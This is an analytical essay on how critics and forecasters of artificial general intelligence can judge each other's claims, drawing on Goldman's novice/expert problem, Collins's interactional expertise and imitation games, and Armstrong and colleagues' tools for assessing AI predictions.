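# Speculation about artificial general intelligence: can critics and forecasters judge each other's claims?

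## Who is arguing about AGI, and over what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. People who develop AI or forecast its progress publish estimates of when AGI will arrive and what will follow. Philosophers, historians, social scientists, journalists and a good number of computer scientists dispute many of those estimates. Each side also often holds that the other isn't competent to judge.

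### One word, several definitions

The most quoted definition of AGI comes from the 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", meaning work that somebody would pay for.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead measure AI against the mind of "a well-educated adult". They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of intelligence testing, and derive ten components worth 10 per cent each. These include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision and the storing of long-term memories. A system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Both models are now well out of date, but GPT-5's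 results show how the definition works, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. The group says it is defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and that the score does not directly predict automation, so a system could reach 100 per cent and still fail OpenAI's test.

Four months later, a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a specialist in AI ethics declared in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) require no more of AI than people require of one another. Erika Johnson's account of the article for the University of California lists their tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, then revolutionary discoveries. The models of early 2026 met the first two tiers, and few humans meet the last.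 Progress over four months probably explains little of the gap between this verdict and the 57 per cent score. Hendrycks and colleagues require every major human ability, including memory, while Chen and colleagues set aside traits that people merely happen to have through evolution.

Forecast dates also depend on how AGI is defined. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which could also devise new scientific theories or compose symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expects three to six years between the two, so two people who agree with him about everything could still give dates that far apart if one means minimal AGI and the other means full AGI.

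The definition of AGI has also had financial consequences. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft long contained a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), traces its versions. Under a 2023 agreement, which journalists uncovered the next year, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would decide whether AGI had been achieved. In April 2026 they apparently dropped the clause. A day earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), had restated AGI as the company's mission in *Our principles* without defining it.

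*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that rival definitions may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word". That seems right for the definitions above. One concerns labour markets, another the human cognitive profile, and the *Nature* article's what we already accept as intelligence in a stranger.

### The people in the argument

Researchers and executives at AI companies have the closest view of the technology. They include Legg and Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, reviews forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. It says company leaders have the best view of coming systems and the best recent forecasting record, but also an incentive to hype and a history of excessive optimism.

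Independent forecasters publish dated or probabilistic estimates from outside the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario "AI 2027", is among the best known. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The categories overlap. Eli Lifland, for example, worked on "AI 2027" and is a leader of Samotsvety, a group of successful superforecasters.

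The technical sceptics are AI or computing researchers who doubt that AGI is near or that it will have the effects predicted for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case among them, in "AI as Normal Technology" and related essays. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, has for years dismissed warnings of existential danger as overblown.

Non-technical critics come to the subject from writing, philosophy, history or social science. Mark O'Connell argues in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all* (2026) that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's need for investment. The essayist Freddie deBoer points out in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that people in every era have believed they were about to live through a great break in history, and he thinks this impulse deserves distrust.

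Technical background doesn't neatly separate people who expect AGI soon from people who doubt it. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who led the public warnings about AI after ChatGPT appeared, according to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). The same guide describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, as a self-taught theorist. According to his own profile, Kokotajlo left a philosophy doctorate unfinished and then worked at forecasting and AI organisations, including OpenAI. The *Nature* article, which claims that AGI has already been achieved, has a philosopher of science as its lead author.

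Surveys of the wider profession suggest the same, with some caveats. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 authors of AI papers. Asked what worried them most, 3 per cent named existential risk, while the most common answer, malicious use by people, drew about 11 per cent. The paper also cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But its own survey dates from the summer of 2024, a long time ago in this field, and a question about one's greatest worry does not measure when one expects AGI. Somebody who expects it next year may still worry most about criminals using it. The figures do rule out treating "AI researchers" as a bloc that shares the views of company leaders.

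### Four claims that travel together

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments about AI risk into premises and classifies them as definitional, factual, causal or moral. According to the paper, disputes about extinction are mostly about causal premises concerning complex systems, chiefly whether their behaviour follows from design or emerges unplanned, while disputes about jobs depend on whether theories built on past technologies still apply. Arguments about AGI need the same kind of analysis, because a single sentence such as "AGI will transform the world by 2030" makes several claims that require different kinds of knowledge to assess.

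Some claims concern what AI can do now. Checking them requires access to the model, a fair test, and knowledge of the subject. A lawyer, for example, can judge an AI-drafted contract better than most engineers can. Outsiders can do much of this checking with released models. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, faults the writer Jia Tolentino for condemning AI in *The New Yorker* while admitting that she had never used ChatGPT. Not all of Tolentino's worries about loneliness and bias depend on personal use, but a critic who has never tried the product has no first-hand evidence of what it can do.

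Claims about when AI will reach some level rest on trends and on judgements about whether they will last. One much-used trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures software tasks by how long they take skilled people, then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Extending the trend requires some knowledge of computing power, data, money and research methods, and of how forecasts go wrong. Building AI does not teach someone all of this. As 80,000 Hours observes, a researcher can publish on one type of algorithm without being any good at predicting the field. DeBoer's point about recurrent prophecies, which takes no engineering knowledge to make, is a reason to start out doubtful about claims on timing, but it doesn't show whether this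 particular trend will last.

People also argue about what AGI would do to society, a question on which engineers have no special authority. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread through the economy because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, and that AI faces the same delays. They also separate a system's capability from the power people grant it. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on patients. They therefore think OpenAI's definition describes the world rather than the system, so no laboratory test of a model could confirm that it had been met. Economic history, law and the study of organisations are all relevant to this argument. Technical knowledge still matters for one question, because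 Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about AI speeding up its own development without limit, and they want early-warning systems for it.

Some critics question whether "AGI" refers to anything at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects several popular definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not make a machine general. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* article, objects more to the article's question than to its argument. Philosophers raised further objections in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin revived an old argument that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. On his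 view, judging whether a system is intelligent therefore requires knowing how it produces its answers as well as how it behaves. Daniel Story noted that the *Nature* article first characterises general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred bias.

Story could find that problem by reading carefully, without any knowledge of neural networks. But if the inner workings matter, a philosopher who wants to apply Maudlin's argument to an actual model depends on people who study those workings.

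In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) shows how far someone can accept one of these claims while resisting the others. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" consisting of three predictions: within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress; this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task; and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams favours what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Its adherents accept that capabilities are rising fast and do not assume that human abilities rest on something machines could never copy, but they doubt the speed and scale of what comes next, on the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary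 evidence. Williams counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among them.

He concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that even the strongest don't refute the predicted direction of change. This helps sort the disputes about timing and effects. It helps less with disputes about the concept of AGI, since Maudlin could accept that a machine has every capability Williams lists and still deny that it is intelligent.

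### The argument in December 2026

The background to this debate has changed quickly. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and an independent check has confirmed the proof. Williams also cites a computer-checked AI proof of another Millennium Prize problem and the thousands of unknown security flaws that AI systems found in widely used software that year. METR judged that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably in large part because of AI itself. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, and warnings from their own staff have become front-page news.

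Irish newspapers covered most of the argument within eight days that September. On the 15th, the *Irish Examiner* published *Could AI really kill off humanity within the decade?*, in which Kate Devlin (2026), a professor of AI and society at King's College London, was asked to explain what lay behind the claims of Anthropic researchers. On the 19th, Mark O'Connell wrote in *The Irish Times* that such claims help the industry to raise money. On the 22nd, the same paper ran Hugh Linehan's (2026) column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, with a standfirst containing the complaint that media coverage leaves us "uncomfortably short on answers". Readers have good reason to listen to all sides, which makes it hard to decide whom to believe. Company researchers have seen the models, Devlin studies AI's place in society, and O'Connell has listened to these predictions for a decade. But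 they know about different things, so O'Connell could be right about the money and the researchers right about the danger.

By December some commentators were less patient. Jennifer O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, found it odd that the people issuing warnings never seem able to name a project or company that could be shut down. A lay reader can fairly raise that objection without knowing any computer science, but may not be able to judge whether a particular warning is true. The column's example of that week's alarm was a call by technology companies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Few newspaper readers could assess that call for themselves.

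Accusations of incompetence in the AGI debate go beyond those between engineers and humanists. Mounk makes one against an essayist who had never used ChatGPT. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls many AI researchers "wrong experts", because skill in developing AI is not skill in making it safe. O'Donovan and colleagues, social scientists who study science and technology, object to surveys that treat AI researchers as having privileged access to the future. If they are all partly right, nobody in the dispute is competent to judge the whole of it. This raises the question of whether critics who have never trained a model can judge forecasts, and whether forecasters who have never studied history, philosophy or economics can judge criticisms.

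## Can someone without technical knowledge judge a technical claim?

A newspaper reader faced with an AI researcher and a sceptic has much the same difficulty as a patient whose two doctors disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001). A novice hears two experts make incompatible claims, has no reliable opinion on the subject, and must decide without time to become an expert. Goldman thinks novices can sometimes do better than the blind trust that another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described as unavoidable. He suggests five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, third parties' opinions of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

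All five are ways of judging the speakers. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that the alternative is to judge the issue oneself, which looks unpromising when the experts have years of training and the novice has none.

Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. We can't yet identify the experts on the arrival of AGI by that standard, because we don't know whose beliefs are true. But he also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and who holds which views about it. A well-read journalist could be an expert on AGI in that sense.

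### What a novice can find out

Many premises in public arguments about AGI are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. Whether a training method will keep working at ten times the scale is esoteric for most people, though they can look up how long electricity took to reach factories. A novice can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never answers one of them, that is some evidence that the first knows more, but Goldman warns against mistaking a polished manner for knowledge. In the AGI debate it is often hard to tell who has failed to answer whom, because a forecaster who extends a trend in AI capabilities and a historian who describes the slow spread of electricity may be talking about different things.

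Credentials help less than usual, since winners of the same Turing Award disagree about the danger of AGI, and they won it for building AI rather than predicting it. A speaker's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies also have a stake in AGI, which is a reason to discount their claims but not to believe the opposite.

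Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is the prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only someone with astronomical knowledge can assess it today, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check it by looking up. If someone's predictions of this kind keep turning out right, we can infer that they know something we don't, even if we never learn how they make them.

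Most predictions of AGI itself can't be checked yet because their dates haven't arrived, but some related ones can. *Making AI Inevitable* (Mark Fisher and John Severini, 2025) describes one from each side. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such extrapolations, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, though he called the forecast notional. In the United States, adoption has reached about 92 per cent. A reader can see that both predictions were wrong without any technical knowledge, although one wrong prediction is weak evidence about a person's general reliability.

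### Ten researchers and one source

It is tempting to count heads. Goldman's objection to doing so is easiest to see with numbers.

Suppose a researcher says that AGI will arrive by 2030, and that such a researcher would say this 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. The researcher is then twice as likely to make the claim if it is true (a likelihood ratio of 2), so a listener should double the odds they give it. Someone who started at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent.

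If nine more researchers say the same, and each reached the conclusion independently, each doubles the odds again. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the listener's confidence above 99 per cent.

But perhaps the other nine read the first researcher's forecast and repeated it. Call the first researcher X, one of the others Y, and the claim H. What Y's agreement adds is this ratio:

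P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false)

If Y would repeat X's forecast whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1. Multiplying by 1 nine times changes nothing, so the listener should stay at 18 per cent. Goldman calls someone like Y a "non-discriminating reflector". Someone who repeats only 40 per cent of X's claims also adds no evidence if they repeat 40 per cent of the true ones and 40 per cent of the false ones.

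Most real researchers fall somewhere between these cases. If each of the nine did a little checking, enough for a ratio of 1.1, the listener would end at about 34 per cent, far closer to the result for one researcher than for ten.

AI researchers read the same papers and often argue from the same few trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The same is true of ten columnists who have all read the same sceptical essay. By Goldman's account, one researcher's agreement with another does count if the first looked for faults in the second's reasoning and found none. It also matters how the people being counted were chosen. Fisher and Severini note that the surveys behind Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew about 68 per cent of their respondents from conferences run by the people conducting the polls.

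David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to apply the principle with care is that some followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If nine capable researchers looked at dozens of forecasts and all settled on the same one, their choice is evidence about the forecaster, and the ratio is above 1 even though none of them did any forecasting. So a novice needs to know how the nine came to agree, which newspapers seldom report.

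### Learning to talk like a physicist

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, discuss outsiders who, unlike Goldman's novice, stop being novices without learning to do the work. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with the people who do it. People acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in specialists' conversation, and Collins and Evans hold that the resulting understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that we already rely on interactional expertise, since managers of large scientific projects and members of funding committees make technical decisions mostly by talking, often about work they have never done.

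Reading the journals is not enough to judge a technical claim. Collins calls the knowledge a diligent reader gets from them "primary source knowledge", and Cardiff University's *Publications* summarises a case study by Martin Weinel of how it can mislead. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, read scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals and clinics from using it to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The papers were real, but Mbeki mistook the claims of a few mavericks for one side of a live scientific debate.

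Collins found a less tragic example among physicists who detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a paper claiming new evidence for his earlier detections. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. Physicists no longer took Weber seriously, which an outsider could not have learned from the paper.

Collins spent decades among these physicists and tested his own interactional expertise with an "imitation game", adapted from Alan Turing's test for machines. A specialist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another gravitational-wave physicist. The rules banned mathematical questions. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

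By 2015 Collins was attending only about one meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much of his expertise he had lost. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a second test with eight new questions and several comparison groups. Markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists new to the subject |
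|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three physicists from nearby fields | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department. The social scientists in the right-hand column could barely tell anyone apart. Being a scientist in a nearby field gave people only a small advantage, so in the AGI debate, a degree in computer science may not be much evidence that someone understands how companies train the largest models. People without the relevant expertise were also poor at recognising it in others, which supports Goldman's worry about novices who rely on their impressions of a debate.

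Collins's team tried the game on other groups. Blind people passed as sighted 86 per cent of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only 13 per cent of the time. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, few of whom spend much time talking with blind people.

These experiments were small, and the most famous one had a single subject. In *Spot the physicist*, a review in Physics World, the reviewer objects to the ban on mathematics, which an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told him or her was central to the work. The reviewer would also rather have a paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass the test. The 2015 marks count somewhat against that preference, though answering eight questions in words is much easier than finding the mistake in a paper.

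A critic of AI could probably pass without being able to program a neural network. But the critic would have to explain why a model can score well on a test and still fail at the work the test is supposed to represent, or say which of the month's announced results people in the field disbelieve, and why. That takes regular, ongoing contact with people who train and test models. Collins lost marks in 2015 partly because his explanation of one source of noise in the detectors was outdated, though it had been correct ten years earlier. An AI critic's knowledge could become outdated within months. Collins found it even harder to replace his knowledge of which people to take seriously, and much of the equivalent gossip about AI now takes place inside companies.

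A written test would no longer prove much about a critic's technical knowledge. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), ChatGPT's answers to questions about gravitational waves mostly scored between 6 and 9 out of 10, while a chatbot based on fringe papers scored 2 or less. A critic with no knowledge of AI could presumably get decent answers about AI from ChatGPT too, so the examiners would have to insist on a live conversation.

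### The certainty trough

Collins and Evans give reasons to trust people close to the work, or at least close to those who do it. But being close doesn't always make people confident. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie plotted uncertainty against distance from the production of knowledge and called the resulting curve the certainty trough. Uncertainty is high among those who do the research, lower among people at a middle distance, who are committed to the technology but know it through reports and official figures, and high again among outsiders who distrust the institutions involved or favour a rival technology.

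Missile accuracy is an example of how this can happen. The New York Review of Books interviewed scientists and former officials about "bias", the distance between the centre of a cluster of missile impacts and the centre of the target. They thought bias made it impossible to achieve the quoted accuracies with any certainty, yet the problem had led "a semi-secret existence" for a decade. People who saw only the official figures could not have known about it.

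Someone without technical knowledge could easily miss the uncertainty in a claim about AI. People who test models know how much a result can change with the choice of tasks, but an investor or a minister may hear only that the length of task an AI can complete doubles every few months. Shane Legg's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 is an admission of doubt, but that doubt tends to get lost in headlines.

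The curve for AGI may not have this shape. Some people very close to the technology are confident, and some of the most confident dismissals come from people far from it. A fair test would ask people at different distances the same question and compare how wide a range of dates each gives. The trough also describes confidence rather than accuracy, so the people who build AI could have more doubts than everyone else and still be wrong. Even so, it gives a novice good reason to ask an expert what the people who produced the figures are unsure about.

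### Is the dispute technical at all?

Fisher and Severini, who are political scientists, think much of the argument about AGI isn't technical in the first place. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. In their view three questions divide the camps, and science can't prove the answer to any of them:

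1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
2. Over what span of time can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Will innovation accelerate, continue at a steady rate or stagnate?

Fisher and Severini treat the last question as a contest between bottlenecks and the innovations that overcome them. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, each one makes the next easier, and growth accelerates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady. If bottlenecks outpace innovations, each advance takes more effort than the one before. They cite economists' evidence that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years.

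One example is the long argument between Modis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that human and machine intelligence will merge in the 2040s. Modis's research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology, while Modis sees the steep middle part of a curve that will flatten. They disagree about the same data, and engineering knowledge would not tell either of them which curve it follows.

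Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate needs far more political theorists and philosophers of knowledge, history, science and technology. They also say that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, because they must answer all three questions in their favour.

That second conclusion is too strong. Someone can expect AGI within five years by extending a recent trend, without any theory of history since the Big Bang. A machine also doesn't have to be recognised as intelligent before it changes the economy. An employer can replace an accountant with software without having a view on whether the software understands accounting. Fisher and Severini themselves accept that many disputes about scaling up AI are highly technical and justify deferring to specialists.

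Technical results have since settled, or at least narrowed, some disputes. The clearest case is Collins's 2016 claim that in real computing "fluent speech is a distant dream", which fitted his view that computers cannot join a society and so cannot fully share its language. Chatbots now write fluently about his specialism. He may still be right that they lack something people acquire by living among other people, but he was wrong about what they could do without it.

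Other sceptical arguments still hold in a narrower form. Fisher and Severini quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that AI trained on human behaviour would not outperform humans where "there is no good information on what the desired outcome is". This year's mathematical proofs show that AI can produce results no human had found. But a proof checker gives very good information about whether a proof works, and nothing comparable exists for managing a hospital. Fisher and Severini also raise the possibility of "model collapse", in which AI systems degrade by learning from their own output. This may well happen under some conditions, but it has not stopped models from improving.

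The question about acceleration has also become partly technical. METR's finding that AI is probably helping to speed up Anthropic's progress is evidence about whether innovations can speed up progress despite bottlenecks, at least within AI research. It is much weaker evidence about clinical trials or house building. No experiment has settled whether a capable machine is intelligent or how a society will respond to one, and Fisher and Severini are right to want other kinds of expert for those questions. Technical tests have been most successful at refuting predictions that a machine would not be able to do some particular thing. A critic who makes such a prediction is making a technical claim, whatever the critic's own field.

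### When the forecaster is the novice

A forecaster reading an economic historian lacks expertise, just as a historian reading about neural networks does, but the forecaster is worse off in one respect. The historian can wait to see which forecasts turn out to be right. Historians mostly make claims about the past, and no single event will settle a dispute over why electricity took so long to transform factories. Philosophers' disputes about meaning may never be settled. Forecasters judging their critics therefore largely lack Goldman's best kind of evidence, a track record.

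Forecasters have some relevant skills. They are used to asking how often something has happened before, and they can notice when a critic has picked one convenient precedent. They can also follow many philosophical arguments directly. For example, the old look-up table argument that Tim Maudlin revived requires no laboratory data and hardly any specialist vocabulary, so a forecaster who thinks it fails can say where.

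Claims about history and institutions are harder to judge, because judging them depends heavily on knowing which comparisons specialists have already rejected. A forecaster who reads three papers on the spread of electricity has primary source knowledge, which carries the same risk as it did for Mbeki. Collins's game would be a good way to find out which forecasters know more than that. Economic historians could set questions about why factories were slow to reorganise around electric motors, then try to tell the forecasters' answers from their colleagues'.

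Some evidence suggests that forecasters can learn to judge claims outside their own field. Robert Evans found that economic forecasters rely on much more than their models, according to Cardiff University's summary of his study. They talk constantly with academics, policy-makers and business people, and use what they hear to adjust and interpret their predictions. AI forecasters could do the same with historians and officials, if those people are willing to talk.

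Fisher and Severini partly blame universities for weak historical arguments about AI, because the disciplines best placed to study very long-run technological change have tended to dismiss the subject, especially when it comes from the technology industry. People in the industry kept discussing it without these academics, and developed a vocabulary of "accelerating change" and "phases of history" that mainstream historians seldom use.

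## Criteria for telling an informed estimate from a fantasy

Goldman's novice mostly has to judge the people who make the claims, but a reader can often see some differences in the quality of the claims themselves without knowing much about AI or the author. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) sorted predictions about human-level AI into types and proposed several tools for examining them. The tools are useful, though some have held up better than others.

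### Four types of prediction, six ways of making one

Armstrong and colleagues count any statement about future AI as a prediction if it could turn out to be false. They distinguish four types:

- **Timelines** give a date for a milestone. Alan Turing's expectation that machines would do well at his imitation game by 2000 is an example.
- **Scenarios** describe what would follow if some condition were met, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI became cheap to run and easy to copy.
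- **Plans** state that a particular method would work, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer.
- **Issues and metastatements** concern obstacles to AI, or the field as a whole. They include every claim that AI is impossible.

We can test a timeline when its date arrives, but we can test a scenario only if its condition comes about. If human-level AI stays expensive, for example, we will never learn whether cheap copies would have put everyone out of work.

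The paper also lists six ways of arriving at a prediction. A causal model derives a result from known causes, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a pattern without explaining it. Examples include the standard one, Moore's law, which is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and METR's trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete. The outside view groups a case with others that seem similar. The remaining three are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

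Most predictions combine several of these, and the part that rests on judgement is often hard to see. A forecaster may use Moore's law to estimate the year in which computers will reach a certain power, but the belief that this much power is enough for AGI is the forecaster's opinion. Armstrong and colleagues trust explicit models more than unaided judgement, partly because experts are often better at designing a model than at predicting. They also warn that eminent historians, physicists and chief executives are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else.

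### Finding the claim and its hidden premises

Before judging a prediction, a reader has to work out what it excludes, which may be less than it seems. Bruce Edmonds, for example, argued from a mathematical result that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, a program could still outperform every human in every situation that a human will ever meet, so the result barely constrains the future. The more recent *AI Must Embrace Specialization* argues that human cognition isn't really general. This also excludes very little, because a machine could lack generality in that sense and still do everything we do.

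Philosophical arguments sometimes have to be turned into predictions before they can be tested. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that machines could never equal minds. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains a sentence that amounts to "there is no proof of this sentence". The system cannot prove it, but a human, Lucas thought, can see that it is true. His conclusion puts no limit on what a machine might do, so nobody can test it directly. Armstrong and colleagues draw a weaker prediction from the intuition behind it, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. Today's language models discuss Gödel's theorem without obvious difficulty, which counts against the weaker prediction, though Lucas could reply that he never made it.

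Lucas also assumes, without saying so, that a program on a real computer is an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything its rules allow. Neither real programs nor people work this way. Someone who rejects his conclusion can therefore accept the theorem and dispute only this assumption, which is a much smaller disagreement.

Extraction is easy to abuse. Armstrong and colleagues cite Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning arguments, which begins with the tricks of stretching an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own. A critic stretches a forecast by turning "a 50 per cent chance by 2028" into "AGI is coming in 2028", and a forecaster stretches a criticism by attacking "never" when the critic said "decades".

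Stating a prediction's premise explicitly usually makes the prediction weaker but more likely to be true, because it no longer covers futures in which the premise is false.

### Changing the history, changing the author

Trends are hard to examine in this way because they don't come with stated premises. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether the trend would still have appeared. They try this on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the dates of humanity's great transformations (larger brains, hunting, farming and industry) form a pattern that predicts the next one. But the ancient Greeks might have started a slow industrial revolution, or Europe might have had little coal. Either would have changed the dates, so the pattern looks partly accidental. Moore's law looks less accidental, because it is hard to imagine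 the past fifty years of technological civilisation without exponential growth in computing, although that growth may have depended on free markets.

METR's trend probably falls somewhere in between. If ChatGPT had flopped and investors had stayed away, AI companies could hardly have paid for ever larger models, and the length of task that AI can complete would presumably have grown more slowly. Extending the trend therefore assumes that investment will continue. It may, so this doesn't show that the trend will end, but it gives sceptics a specific assumption to check. Historians are likely to be better than engineers at this test, because it depends on knowing what else could have happened.

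Another tool counters the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone impressive in one respect is impressive in others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that a non-expert's prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the argument seems better or worse as the name changes, the reader is judging the name. The researchers don't apply this rule to experts, whose experience may justify some trust in a step in their argument that they can't fully defend. Even so, imagining another author quickly shows how much of an expert's case rests on trust.

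Armstrong and colleagues say these tools provide only weak evidence. They admit that by any reasonable measure the founders of AI in the 1950s should have been better predictors than the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, but Dreyfus turned out to be closer to the truth.

### When experts judge well

Whether experts deserve trust depends heavily on what they are judging. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that decision researchers and cognitive scientists had reached different conclusions about experts. The decision researchers had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, which deal with behaviour, while the cognitive scientists had studied fields such as physics, where the subject holds still. Shanteau attributed the disagreement to the tasks. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list of the features that matter, which in plain words are these:

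| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they are judging stays the same | It keeps changing |
| They are judging objects | They are judging how people behave |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree even about that |
| Outcomes are fairly predictable | Outcomes are hard to predict |
| People accept that some errors will happen | People expect almost none |
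| The same task comes up repeatedly | Each task is a one-off |
| They find out whether they were right | They don't find out |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only their own impressions |
| They can split the problem into parts | They have to take it whole |
| Aids such as checklists and formulas are common | Such aids are rare |

Estimating when AGI will arrive has almost all the features of tasks that experts perform poorly. The only clear exception Armstrong and colleagues find is that everyone expects such estimates to contain errors.

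The lack of feedback is the most serious problem. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that people become experts through experience only if it gives them immediate and accurate feedback, which requires a predictable task. Strong chess players, for example, need about ten years of serious play to learn the 50,000 to 100,000 patterns that a master recognises at once, according to an estimate that the psychologists Kahneman and Klein cite. They learn the result of every game within hours. Someone who predicted in 2016 that AGI would arrive in 2040 has also had ten years of experience, but doesn't yet know whether that prediction was right.

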